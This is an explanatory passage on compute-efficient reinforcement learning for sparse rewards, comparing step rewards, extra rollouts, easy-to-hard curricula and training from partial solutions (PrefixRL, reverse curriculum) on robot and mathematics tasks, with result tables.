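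The researchers applied the method to π0, a robot-control model with 3.3 billion parameters, on four simulated tasks that it initially completed 10% to 30% of the time. With step rewards, it needed about half as many environment steps to reach 90% success. They also trained a smaller policy on a real robot arm to move a toy corncob into a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. Step rewards brought it above 80% success on all three tasks, while outcome rewards alone produced no improvement on two of them.

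Halving the number of attempts can easily save more than the classifier costs. Suppose each attempt takes a minute, including resetting the scene, and the operator earns $45 an hour. Cutting 1,000 attempts to 500 then saves about eight hours of robot time and $375 in wages. Five extra hours of GPU time would cost $10 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. The operator's time matters here because a person judged every real-robot attempt.

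Success visitation matching still needs successes to learn from, so if the policy never succeeds, the developer has to supply demonstrations. In a test with 200 demonstrations and a policy trained from scratch, the method did about as well as GAIL, which is older and learns from demonstrations without using the outcome reward.

The number of interactions can also be the right measure when software is slow. If an agent's tests take ten minutes and the GPUs sit idle until they finish, halving the number of runs may nearly halve the training time. But if a developer can run hundreds of test environments at once on cheap processors, the GPUs stay busy and total compute becomes the better measure again. A judge that doubles GPU use could then cost more than the runs it saves.

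### More rollouts and easier problems

A developer could instead spend the money for step rewards on more rollouts. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) directly compares more rollouts with a method that turns right-or-wrong results into denser feedback by having a model revise its own solutions. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the method averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.7% for GRPO with the same number of sampled solutions. Doubling GRPO's samples raised its average only to 52.3%.

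The gain came mainly from the harder benchmarks. On HMMT25, a difficult competition, the method scored 45.4% and GRPO 30.4%, while on MATH the scores were 93.6% and 93.5%. Giving both methods the same number of samples doesn't equalize their total compute, since they train on those samples differently.

Another option is to keep sampling until enough groups are useful. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail, and samples replacements. In Singh and colleagues' tests, this lowered accuracy by 1.8 points when the discarded rollouts counted towards the budget.

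Li and colleagues tried training on easier problems first. They sorted Sudoku puzzles into twelve groups by grid size and difficulty, and regularly tested the policy on a sample from each group. They then trained it on the group with the highest success rate between 30% and 80%, and moved to a harder group once that rate passed 80%. All the methods below started from the same model and had the same rollout budget.

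| Training method | 9 × 9 puzzles solved | All puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.9% | 42.7% |
| DAPO | 8.6% | 54.0% |
| Easier groups first | 21.9% | 58.6% |

The regular tests added less than 10% to training time in Li and colleagues' measurements, so the extra time can't explain the gain over GRPO. When the policy reached the 9 × 9 puzzles after training on the smaller grids, 54.7% of its groups were still useless, but without that training 99.7% would have been.

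The difficulty has to rise gradually. When Li and colleagues grouped the puzzles only by grid size, the policy solved 1.2% of the 9 × 9 puzzles. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) similarly reports that, over three training runs, moving from medium to moderately harder problems improved performance, but moving to still harder ones reduced it.

Qu and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. A policy they trained on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 easier ones solved fewer of the hard problems than a policy trained on the hard ones alone. The policy trained on the mix concentrated on problems where it could already earn rewards. But they mixed all the problems from the start and had no intermediate levels, whereas the Sudoku policy worked through a series of closely related puzzles. Easy problems probably help only if they teach skills that the next level needs.

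### Starting from partly solved problems

If a policy can't solve a ten-step problem, a developer can give it the first eight steps and ask for the last two. The policy then succeeds often enough for outcome rewards to teach it something. Xi, Chen and colleagues introduced a version of this for language models in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024), taking starting points from correct solutions and moving them from near the end back to the beginning. If a policy succeeds when given eight steps but fails when given seven, it probably needs help with the eighth, so outcome rewards can provide information about individual steps.

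With Llama2-7B, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points on eight reasoning tasks. Moving the starting point back in separate stages helped only slightly. Mixing all the starting points during training worked better, because the policy didn't forget what it had learned from one stage while training on the next.

PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, gets correct solutions from the model itself. The researchers chose 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem, then cut each solution at three points between 40% and 80% of its length. The policy trained on the original problems and on versions that started from these partial solutions, but not on the text of the partial solutions themselves.

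Finding correct solutions to hard problems takes a lot of compute, but the developer has to do it only once. At a success rate of 0.1%, a correct solution takes about 1,000 rollouts. GRPO needs about that many for every useful group, while PrefixRL can reuse the same solution throughout training. Including this search, PrefixRL reached the same training reward with about half the compute of the strongest competing method, which trained the model to imitate the solutions before reinforcement learning. Raising rollouts per problem from 8 to 64 improved ordinary reinforcement learning only slowly.

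The policy also got better at solving the original problems from scratch, even in runs that trained only on partly solved versions. It sometimes learned a different approach from the one in the supplied steps.

Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, compared several of these alternatives at equal training compute, using Qwen3-1.7B and about 6,800 hard mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Beliaev's own method adjusts how much of each solution the policy sees so that the policy succeeds about half the time, and withdraws this help towards the end of training.

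| How the training compute was spent | Accuracy on new hard problems |
|---|---|
| GRPO with 8 rollouts per problem | 30.1% |
| GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem | 31.7% |
| GRPO without the problems the policy never solved | 30.8% |
| Imitating the solutions, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| Partial solutions of fixed length | 36.2% |
| Partial solutions of adjusted length | 48.2% |

Part of the gain comes from shorter rollouts, since the policy generates only the rest of each solution. The adjusted method made about two passes through the problems with the compute GRPO needed for one. But GRPO stayed far behind even when it ran for the same number of updates, which took about twice the compute.

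The budget leaves out the roughly 39,000 rollouts that Beliaev used to measure difficulty beforehand. If they were as long as the training rollouts, and generation counts as one pass and training as three, they would add about 17% to the compute, which is too little to explain an 18-point gain. The budget also excludes the cost of obtaining the solutions, which came from a much stronger model. However, solutions found by sampling worked almost as well, at 46.2%.

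None of these experiments compares partial solutions with a good step reward at equal total compute. For hard mathematics with known solutions, the evidence is stronger for partial solutions, which beat outcome-only training even when the budget includes the search for solutions. Partial solutions are harder to use with agents. A developer can restart a text at any point and can often save the state of a software environment, but may be unable to restore a live website or a robot's workspace. In those settings, step rewards learned from complete episodes have fewer alternatives that need little annotation or compute.
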